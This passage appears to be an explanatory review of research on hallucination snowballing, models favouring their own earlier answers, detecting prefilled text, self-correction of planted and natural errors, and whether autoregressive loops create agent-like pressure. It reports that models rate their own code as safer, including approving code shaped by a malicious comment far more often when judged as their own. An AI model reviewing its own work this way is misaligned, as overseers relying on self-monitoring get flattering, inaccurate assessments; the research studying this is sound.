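A model's false statements, often called hallucinations, sometimes lead to more of them. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In one set, the models had to say whether a number was prime; in another, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college; and in the third, whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98%.

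ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim in a new conversation, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make further claims that it can identify as false when asked separately.

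The figures may overstate how much the models knew. Every claim they checked was false, so a model that tended to say no would also score well. A similar bias could explain the low accuracy, since every question in a set had the same correct answer and a habit of giving the other one would be enough to push accuracy below 50%.

These results fit the account of auto-suggestive delusion. A person who writes that a number is not prime has usually found a factor, so a factor is likely to follow. GPT-4 wrote the verdict without finding a factor, then supplied a false one. But the models may instead have imitated how people usually defend an answer, without treating the answer as more probable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a false justification.

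When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models answered all the senator questions correctly and made errors on at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions. The models no longer began with an unsupported verdict, but errors still snowballed within the reasoning in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers. Current models usually reason before they answer hard questions, so the original error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

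### Snowballing in newer models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked claims in long factual answers from newer open models against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the chance of a false claim was 74% after a true claim and about 80% after a false one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chances were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. Larger models made fewer errors after both true and false claims, but the gap between the two error rates grew.

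False claims also became more common towards the end of an answer. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | False claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The 32B model was more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest model was at the start, so the title is misleading if it suggests that users should prefer smaller models. The increase may also have causes other than snowballing, since an answer may begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones.

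The models' uncertainty is more relevant to auto-suggestive delusion. It jumped at the first false claim and halved within one token, while the disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. In an unbroken run of false claims, it was about 30% lower for later claims than for the first. This is what one would expect if a model treated its first guess as settled and built on it.

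In a further experiment, Chakrabarti altered the models' probabilities during generation to avoid tokens on which a model and a stronger one disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60% of the second false claims. But the correction came from the stronger model, which may have supplied the right facts. Replacing the first false claim with a true one would better test whether reading a false claim causes the next one.

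A simpler explanation relies on associations between words. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", even when he is the wrong answer. If this is right, a user's false premise should mislead a model in the same way as its own false statement. This is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' analysis, in which the problem is that the model handles both alike.

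### Reading its own answer back

A cleaner test measures a model's confidence with and without its earlier answer in view. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They recorded the probability of each option, then asked the model for a final answer with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".

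The second prompt also contained advice from another model, or "xx" in its place. With no advice, rereading its own answer gave the model no new information, so its confidence should have stayed the same. Its confidence was correct to within 0.001 on average when the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible, and it never changed a visible answer. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13% of cases when the answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

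Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and then replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. The model changed the displayed answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they showed its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying. It also gave too much weight to disagreement. With its own answer hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule.

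This is close to the two-box problem, because the model's confidence rises after it reads a choice that adds no information. But Kumaran and colleagues measure confidence by the probabilities of the answer tokens, and people who have just given an answer usually repeat it. Some of the increase may therefore reflect an expectation that the answer will be repeated rather than a higher estimate that it is correct.

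### Judging its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions that appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

In a test on software fixes, a model rated a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time when it judged them in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it rated the fix in the same turn. The bias toward its own work was larger for bad fixes than for good ones. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious comment if it judged the code as its own earlier output. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

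The same reasoning may apply here as with the boxes. When a competent programmer submits a fix, the submission is evidence that the fix works, because the programmer usually has grounds to think so. But a model learns nothing from its own submission that it couldn't find by reading the code. Khullar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave the mechanism open.

Telling the model that it had written the code typically made a difference of less than half a point out of ten. The bias was strongest when the model really had generated the action, and it often vanished for another model's code, even in the same format. The models therefore responded to something that distinguished their own work from other text, but they judged that work more favourably rather than discounting it as evidence. The next section covers why models correct a user's errors more readily than their own.

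### Can a model tell which words are its own?

When the human brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that a deployed language model doesn't distinguish its outputs from its inputs. The paper compares this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggests separating a model's text from the user's.

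A model can't tell from the speaker markers in a chat whether it wrote a word, because developers can insert text into the model's turn, a technique called prefilling. In principle, the model could still detect the insertion. If it had given the word a very low probability, someone else probably wrote it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

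Lindsey then repeated the test while altering the model's internal activations. He recorded the activations for a request to talk about bread, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the difference at positions before the forced reply. The visible text stayed the same, but the model now often said that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the same pattern after the forced word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked afterwards.

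The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models that showed it. Lindsey suggests that part of the network checks whether a word matches the model's earlier prediction. Such a check doesn't require general self-knowledge. He cautions that he used few prompts and that planted activations never occur in normal use.

This kind of check would not solve the two-box problem. "Box 1" has a probability of ½ whether the expert or the model chose it, so it matches the model's prediction either way. A plausible guess about an author also matches the prediction, whether or not the model wrote it. The check works best on words the model would hardly ever write, so it is less useful against auto-suggestive delusion, which comes from words the model might easily write.

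### Beyond single words

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and for each model kept only the questions it always answered the same way. They then inserted text supporting the opposite choice and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With stronger prompting, it detected up to 95% of the inserted reasoning.

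Models could also return to their usual preference without reporting an insertion. After a false earlier answer, Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases, and in another 4% it reported the insertion but still followed it. Differences in writing style mainly affected whether models reported inserted text, while the opposing preference mainly affected whether they returned to their own.

In longer transcripts, the models used unreliable clues to judge whether text was their own. Some, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding attempt as theirs if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. Hidden formatting tags also influenced Claude Opus 4.5's judgments. When models only had to continue a conversation containing replaced text, they almost never mentioned the replacement.

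Post-training, which follows pretraining, may make these abilities usable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues ran related experiments and found that models detected planted concepts best when answering as the trained assistant. They conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. This makes sense because during pretraining a model never reads text it has just generated, so it doesn't need to distinguish its own text from the rest.

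None of these experiments tests whether a model that identifies a statement as its own also stops treating it as evidence. To find out, researchers could have a model guess an unknown fact, confirm that it attributes the guess to itself, and check whether its later probabilities return to where they were before the guess.

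## Can a model correct itself part way through?

When a model writes a wrong number, the number becomes part of the prefix and can carry the error into later text. But the prefix usually also contains the information needed to check the number, so the model has a chance to correct it as it continues.

### Writing as working memory

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A long calculation may need more successive steps than the model has layers. The model can get the extra steps by writing a chain of thought, in which each result becomes input for the next step. The text then serves as working memory, and each new token adds another pass through the layers.

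*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 1,234 × 5,678. The worked solution lists four partial products: 9,872, 8,638, 7,404 and 6,170. It then adds them one at a time, shifting each one further to the left. The first sum is 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, and the last gives 7,006,652. Each step uses only numbers already in the text.

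Suppose the model makes a carrying error and writes 106,252 for the first sum. The two numbers it was adding are still in its context, so it can add them again. But it can't erase 106,252, so every later step must use the second sum and ignore the first. The recovery rate from the A/B example is how often a model does this.

### Noticing, saying so and changing course

A correction has three parts: the model detects the error, writes that something is wrong, and continues differently. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a model can write the right sum without mentioning the error, or announce a mistake and then repeat the same wrong sum, 106,252.

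Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often planted errors lead to each outcome. They took 7,691 correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, altered one step in each, cut off the text there and had the model continue. On mathematics problems they changed a number or an operator. On the other tests they altered the argument, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer. Another model then sorted the 21,238 continuations:

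| Test | Accuracy with no planted error | Recovered silently | Recovered after pointing out the error | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 75% | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 58% | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| All three | – | 45% | 27% | 28% |

The last column is reliable. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed on it every time, and their labels matched the judging model's in 96% of cases. The split between silent and explicit recovery is much less certain, because the silent share of recoveries ranged from 4% to 89% when Jia and Mu reworded the judging instructions. The human labels suggest that the table overstates how often the model pointed out the error.

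Gemma followed planted errors more often on tasks that were harder for it, even though it had originally answered every question in the experiment correctly. Within MMLU, it followed 8% of the planted errors in high-school psychology and 54% in global facts.

A silent recovery doesn't prove that the model detected anything, because the model may have worked out the answer directly from the question and never used the altered number. Jia and Mu think that such shortcuts explain most of the silent recoveries in school mathematics.

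### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's turn. In Tsui's example, the model corrects a user who asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." When the user only asks the question and Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's turn, the model doesn't correct it.

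Tsui measures the difference as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means reaching the right final answer. A gap of 0 means placement makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn, although it can correct them for a user.

Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average gap was 64.5%. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models really made. Adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's turn reduced the gap by 89.3% on average, with no further training:

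| Test | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in model's turn | Accuracy, error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The effect of "Wait" suggests that the models often had the information needed to correct the error. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

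Tsui traces the gap to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. These are mostly polished answers. In several common datasets, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by a reasoning model, the median example contains 170.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples containing corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The gap fell by 76.0%. Part of this fall came from the model becoming worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three tests, but most of it came from better self-correction. On school mathematics, accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn rose from 2% to 36%.

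The two placements also produce different activations. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it from the activations while the model processed errors in its own turn. On school mathematics, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly changes the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

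### Planted errors and natural ones

Most planted errors are mistakes that the model would not have made. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they were presented as the user's, but only 6% of its own errors, presented the same way, on a harder mathematics test. Leaving out that test's two most difficult sets of problems raised the figure only to 12.5%.

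For natural errors, changing the speaker led models to correct at most about one in nine. The 64.5% figure therefore does not imply that models could fix two thirds of their mistakes if they treated them as someone else's. In the remaining cases, the model may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may fail for a reason unrelated to who seems to be speaking. Tsui describes the smaller figure as a lower bound, and larger models may do better. Still, for these models, the blind spot explains only a small share of the known uncorrected errors.

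Natural errors are harder to fix because a model makes them where its calculation favours the wrong answer, so a second attempt may well go wrong in the same way. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that the problem gets worse as models improve. In its tests, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a strong model avoids shallow errors, so those it still makes are deeper and harder to correct.

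### The effect of the speaker label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the speaker label affects how readily a model points out an error. They put a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory before asking. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each.

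Repeating the claim under an external label made models more likely to reject it explicitly. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations, where the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a stored memory. A tool label raised the rate to only 3%.

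The label doesn't account for the whole increase. The claim appeared only once in the comparison condition, while the other conditions also gave the model a separate copy to examine. Chen and colleagues tested copies set off by brackets or tags without a speaker label, and attribute part of the increase to this separation alone. They also found that models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling mainly made errors visible and did little to improve final accuracy.

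In both studies, the model had not written the text in its "own" turn. This may make little difference to the model, since *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models have only a slight ability to detect edits to their own reasoning, and are no better at detecting these than edits to another model's. Tsui accordingly limits the claim about the blind spot to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

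### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theoretical explanation. They describe how a small disturbance in the network's internal state at one step changes its state at the next, using a matrix J for each step. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over T steps:

F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

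The spectral radius ρ, the size of the largest eigenvalue of F, indicates whether repeated application of F makes a disturbance grow or fade. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu's argument for this threshold doesn't work. They first derive that κ must be below this value and then assert the opposite. When ρ is 1.2, the threshold is −0.09, so any word would pass, and they acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, but by their first theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value.

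They also treat a user's error as a token in the input and the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state. But Tsui inserted both errors as tokens, and a model reads the tokens it generates the same way it reads its input. Tsui's training-data explanation has much better support, because changing the data changed the gap.

### How often ordinary models recover

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model planted an error in them, and the original model continued from the altered text. In one problem about overtime pay, Llama 3.3 70B calculated with the planted rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and redid the calculation.

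The last two models in this table had training in long reasoning:

| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 59% | 18% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% | 9% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% | 12% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% | 42% | 85% | 54% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95% | 66% | 86% | 62% |
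| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

The claim that ordinary models often recover therefore holds for the two large ones but not the three small ones. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors may be unusually easy to correct.

These results conflict with Tsui's less than they seem to. Silver and colleagues compared disturbed solutions with undisturbed ones, and never placed the error in a user's message. A model that recovers from 40% of the errors in its own turn could still show a large gap between the two settings if it corrects 90% of the errors in a user's message. The errors also occur at different points. An error in the first 100 tokens leaves most of the solution still to write, whereas in Tsui's trivial questions the wrong answer is already complete and the model can simply stop.

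Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On school mathematics with an error in the model's own turn, Llama recovered 28% of the time in Tsui's test and 43% in the other, while Qwen recovered 58% of the time in Tsui's test and 42% in the other. These models sometimes recover but often don't, and one paper emphasises the recoveries while the other emphasises the failures.

The contrast with Jia and Mu is harder to explain. Their Gemma model reached the right answer in 96% of its school mathematics continuations, while the larger Gemma in the table did so in only 12%. Jia and Mu altered a single number or operator, which later steps may not always have needed, while the model that planted Silver and colleagues' errors could also change key phrases. No experiment has tested whether this explains the gap. Until one does, a recovery rate measured with planted errors should be treated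 as depending on the errors as much as on the model.

On GSM8K, QwQ also recovered more often when it continued a solution it had begun itself (66% of the time) than one begun by another model (24%). Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts checking its work only in text that resembles its usual style.

### Practising on inserted errors

Wu and colleagues trained language models to recover from errors, much as developers of self-driving cars sometimes shift a simulated camera to one side during training and teach the system to steer back. They used three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles as the tasks. 20% of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models were trained to predict the phrase and the correction,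 but not the error itself.

This barely improved their accuracy. The gains on multiplication were under 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

The models had learned to recognise inserted errors but missed most natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected the natural errors from a second copy of each model, trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. For Gemma on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. Because the natural errors came from the second copy, the tested model's own errors might differ somewhat.

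Wu and colleagues checked whether the inserted errors were of the wrong kind, which could explain the falls. For multiplication, they generated 10,000 inserted errors at each of 100 points where a model had really gone wrong. For all three models, more than 95% of the real errors appeared among them, token for token. They didn't repeat this check for Sudoku, where the fall from 94% to 8% occurred. But Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% was on multiplication, where the inserted errors included 99% of the real ones.

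The context of an error seems to matter as well as its form. Wu and colleagues inserted errors at random places, whereas a model makes its own errors where its calculation tends to go wrong. If it checks 9,872 + 86,380 by adding the numbers again in the same way, it may get 106,252 again and not notice the mistake. The Qwen model's results on multiplication are consistent with this explanation. It recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it wrote the original error again.

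This also fits the internal check described in the previous section, which works best on words that the model would hardly ever write.

### Learning from its own mistakes

If this account is right, a model needs to practise on-policy, correcting its own errors where they occurred. Wu and colleagues argue that this explains the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not train any models that way for comparison. Their models and tasks were also very small, so the result is a reason for caution about inserted errors, but it doesn't prove that supervised training can't work.

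Aviral Kumar and colleagues had described a similar mismatch in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to Wu and colleagues' summary, Kumar's team found that what a model learns from corrections collected in advance can transfer poorly to its own attempts. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its own answers over several turns.

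DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, is the best-known example of a model that learned to correct itself through training. Its developers rewarded correct final answers, and the model came to write long chains of thought in which it often rechecked its work. An earlier version, R1-Zero, developed this behaviour directly from a pretrained model, with no examples to imitate. This kind of training can teach self-correction because the text the model generates during training contains its real mistakes, and its attempts are more likely to earn a reward when it fixes them.

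This explanation fits R1's small losses in Silver and colleagues' table and the near absence of Tsui's blind spot in reasoning models. It also fits the running-total task, where Qwen3 ignored planted errors in thinking mode. But these tests, too, used planted errors, and the reasoning models differ from the others in more than their reinforcement learning. R1, for example, is by far the largest model in Silver and colleagues' study.

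Models with no reinforcement learning of their own can also get some of the benefit. Tsui found that Llama models trained on R1's reasoning had a gap 84.1% smaller than the original models did. This doesn't establish whether such supervised training also helps with natural errors, since Wu and colleagues' models also handled inserted errors well.

### Recovery that doesn't appear in the reasoning

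Models trained on R1's output can recover from a mistake without writing out a correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three such models and of Qwen3-4B. In one case, the mistake carried through the reasoning to a total of $20, but the model still gave the correct final answer of $18.

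On school mathematics, the R1-trained models corrected the error only in the final answer in 55 to 78% of cases, and within their reasoning in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected 43% within its reasoning and another 20% only in the final answer. Phan and colleagues call correcting an error only in the final answer a hidden critique ability.

A simpler explanation is that the models remembered the answers or solved the problems again after they finished reasoning. The same pattern appeared with newly written problems, which counts against memory. It also persisted when the models could see only the faulty reasoning and not the question. This makes it less likely that they solved the problems afresh, although the faulty reasoning may have contained enough information to reconstruct the question.

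The ability almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned wrongly in 17.5% of its ordinary responses to school mathematics problems, and only about one in nine of those responses ended in a right answer. That proportion was even lower for the other models and tests. These rates are close to what Tsui found when presenting natural errors as if they came from a user, although the two tests measure different things.

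Phan and colleagues also compared activations during silent recoveries with those during ordinary correct answers. Adding the average difference to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The gains from adding it were small on ordinary problems. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 89.2% to 89.6% on school mathematics and from 63.3% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, which is one more problem out of 30.

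### Failing to notice or failing to repair

A model that hasn't detected an error has no reason to look for another answer. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested how often this is the problem in four models that don't have a separate reasoning stage. The models worked through mathematics problems and, after every step, stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each of 2,017 failed or flawed solutions. Theron used only problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the model was capable of solving each one.

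The models' stated confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes. At the first wrong step, confidence averaged between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, and at fewer than 2% in the other three models.

Theron then cut off solutions at the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence, and let the models continue. A low confidence of 10% led to more correct answers than a high one of 95%. An explicit warning, "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the right step number filled in, helped more:

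| Model | Correct after 95% confidence | Correct after 10% confidence | Correct after explicit warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 25% | 43% |

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. The claim about detection is well supported, since the models improved when they received an outside warning. But the conclusion understates the difficulty of repair. Even when the warning named the right step, on problems the models could sometimes solve, they failed more often than they succeeded. Wu and colleagues' models also had trouble with repair, sometimes pointing out an error and then repeating it.

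Stated confidence is also only one sign that a model has detected an error. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that a network can respond to an error internally even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Theron's models may therefore have detected some errors that never affected the confidence scores they wrote.

### When reconsidering spoils a right answer

Theron also inserted the same low confidence after correct steps, as a false alarm. The share of solutions that ended correctly fell by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen and 13 for Llama. Llama's drop grew to 22.8 points when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence was low.

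Whether doubt helps overall depends on how often it is justified. If it raises accuracy by G points after a wrong step and lowers it by L points after a correct one, then the share of warnings that must fall on real errors to break even is

L / (G + L)

For Llama without the extra instruction, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so 56% of warnings must be justified. Across the four models and both kinds of prompt, Theron's figures range from 21% to 81%. In the A/B example, indiscriminate doubt would raise both the recovery rate and the error rate. If it doubled both, the long-run share of errors would stay the same.

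Asking a model to review a finished answer carries the same risk. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 study by Jie Huang and colleagues that Silver and colleagues cite, found that models often did worse after reviewing their answers without outside information.

A reasoning model can also state the right answer during its reasoning but end with a wrong one, which Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call answer drift in *Know When to Stop*. They studied 960 solutions to AIME problems by a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Longer solutions were less accurate. Among solutions of similar length, the model recalculated the same numbers more often in the wrong ones. This doesn't prove that recalculating caused the failures, because a model that is stuck will also recalculate more.

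Drift is better evidence, since the model had the right answer and then abandoned it. Standard reinforcement learning can penalise the whole of such a solution, including the part that reached the right answer. Lee and colleagues instead split each solution at the points where the model stated an answer, then rewarded the segments that led to a right answer and penalised those that led to a wrong one.

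The Nemotron model averaged 55.7% on four mathematics tests before this training, 58.1% after the better of two standard methods, and 59.5% when the researchers added their change to that method. With the change, the model also ran into and resolved about twice as many contradictions in its correct solutions as it did after the other standard method, so the training didn't simply teach it to stop early. But on the 2025 AIME, adding the change to the better standard method lowered the score from 50.3% to 47.5%.

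## Does running the loop, without training, push a predictor toward agency?

A model that reads its own output can affect its future input. Some AI safety researchers worry that such a model might begin to produce outputs for the sake of that effect, and so behave less like a predictor and more like an agent with aims. Models' text often shows planning and purpose because people's text does, and researchers disagree about whether the loop itself adds anything.

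### A test for agent-like pressure

Agent-like pressure is any process that favours outputs because of their effects on what the system later receives. The process can be a training method, a search procedure or a person who keeps some results and discards others. The system itself needn't want anything. We can test for this pressure by holding fixed how well each output suits the present prefix, changing only what would come afterwards, and checking whether the process favours a different output.

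Pretraining does not reward a model's predictions for their effects on later text. With teacher forcing, every prefix comes from the training data, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing its later inputs.

Suppose that after a certain prefix, half of the texts in the data continue with a standard legal notice and half with a reader's letter. Uncertainty is measured here in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The notice hardly varies, so the text after that choice has only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, while the letter has 2 bits. If q is the probability that the model gives to the notice, and it predicts the rest of each text as well as possible, its pretraining loss is

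½ log₂(1/q) + ½ log₂(1/(1 − q)) + 1.05

where 1.05 is the average of 0.1 and 2. Now imagine a different system, scored on how surprising its own rollouts are to it. Its average score is

q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)) + 0.1q + 2(1 − q)

| Probability of the notice | Pretraining loss (bits) | Surprise at own rollouts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 90% | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 4.38 | 0.20 |
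| 100% | infinite | 0.10 |

The two scores are equal at 50% and then move in opposite directions. Pretraining keeps the model at 50%, while the other system would learn to always write the notice. If the letters' uncertainty fell to 0.01 bits, below that of the notices, pretraining would still favour 50%, but the other system would do best by always writing the letter. That system is the only one under agent-like pressure, because it alone responds to a change in what comes afterwards.

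Ordinary sampling produces the notice half the time and the letter the other half. Changing the temperature doesn't change this, because it acts only on the next step's probabilities, which are equal.

Beam search is an exception because it compares partial texts by their total probability. If the most common version of the notice makes up 98.7% of notices, its total probability is about 49%. If the letter has four equally likely versions, each has 12.5%. Beam search therefore picks the notice because of the text that follows it. This is agent-like pressure even though the weights are fixed, but it extends only as far as the search looks ahead. It favours predictable text, which in GPT-2's case mostly meant repetition.

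### Preparing for later words

Pretraining does look ahead in one respect. At each position, the network computes internal results that it can read again at later positions, and gradient descent adjusts this computation to lower the later losses too. Imagine that the network had a separate copy of its weights, θᵢ, for each position i. The training signal for that copy would be the sum of

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ for j = i, i + 1, …, n

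where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. Every term with j greater than i rewards work done now that helps only later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such work pre-caching. In the alternative, breadcrumbs, the network computes whatever helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they trained some models "myopically", with all the later terms removed.

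They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x and usually only has to return it. Occasionally it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. When the sum was required only 1% of the time, the normally trained model had an error of 0.096, the myopic model had 1.10, and a model that always answered zero would have had 1.26. The normal model computed each sine even though there was a 90% chance that it would never be needed.

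The effect was much smaller in natural language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs. Preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters Wu and colleagues tested, and today's models are far larger.

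Later losses therefore reward the network for preparing for the future but not for steering it. At the point where a text could continue with the notice or the letter, the network can store information that will help with either. It can't influence which one comes, because the data is already fixed. The probability it gives to the notice affects only the loss at that point.

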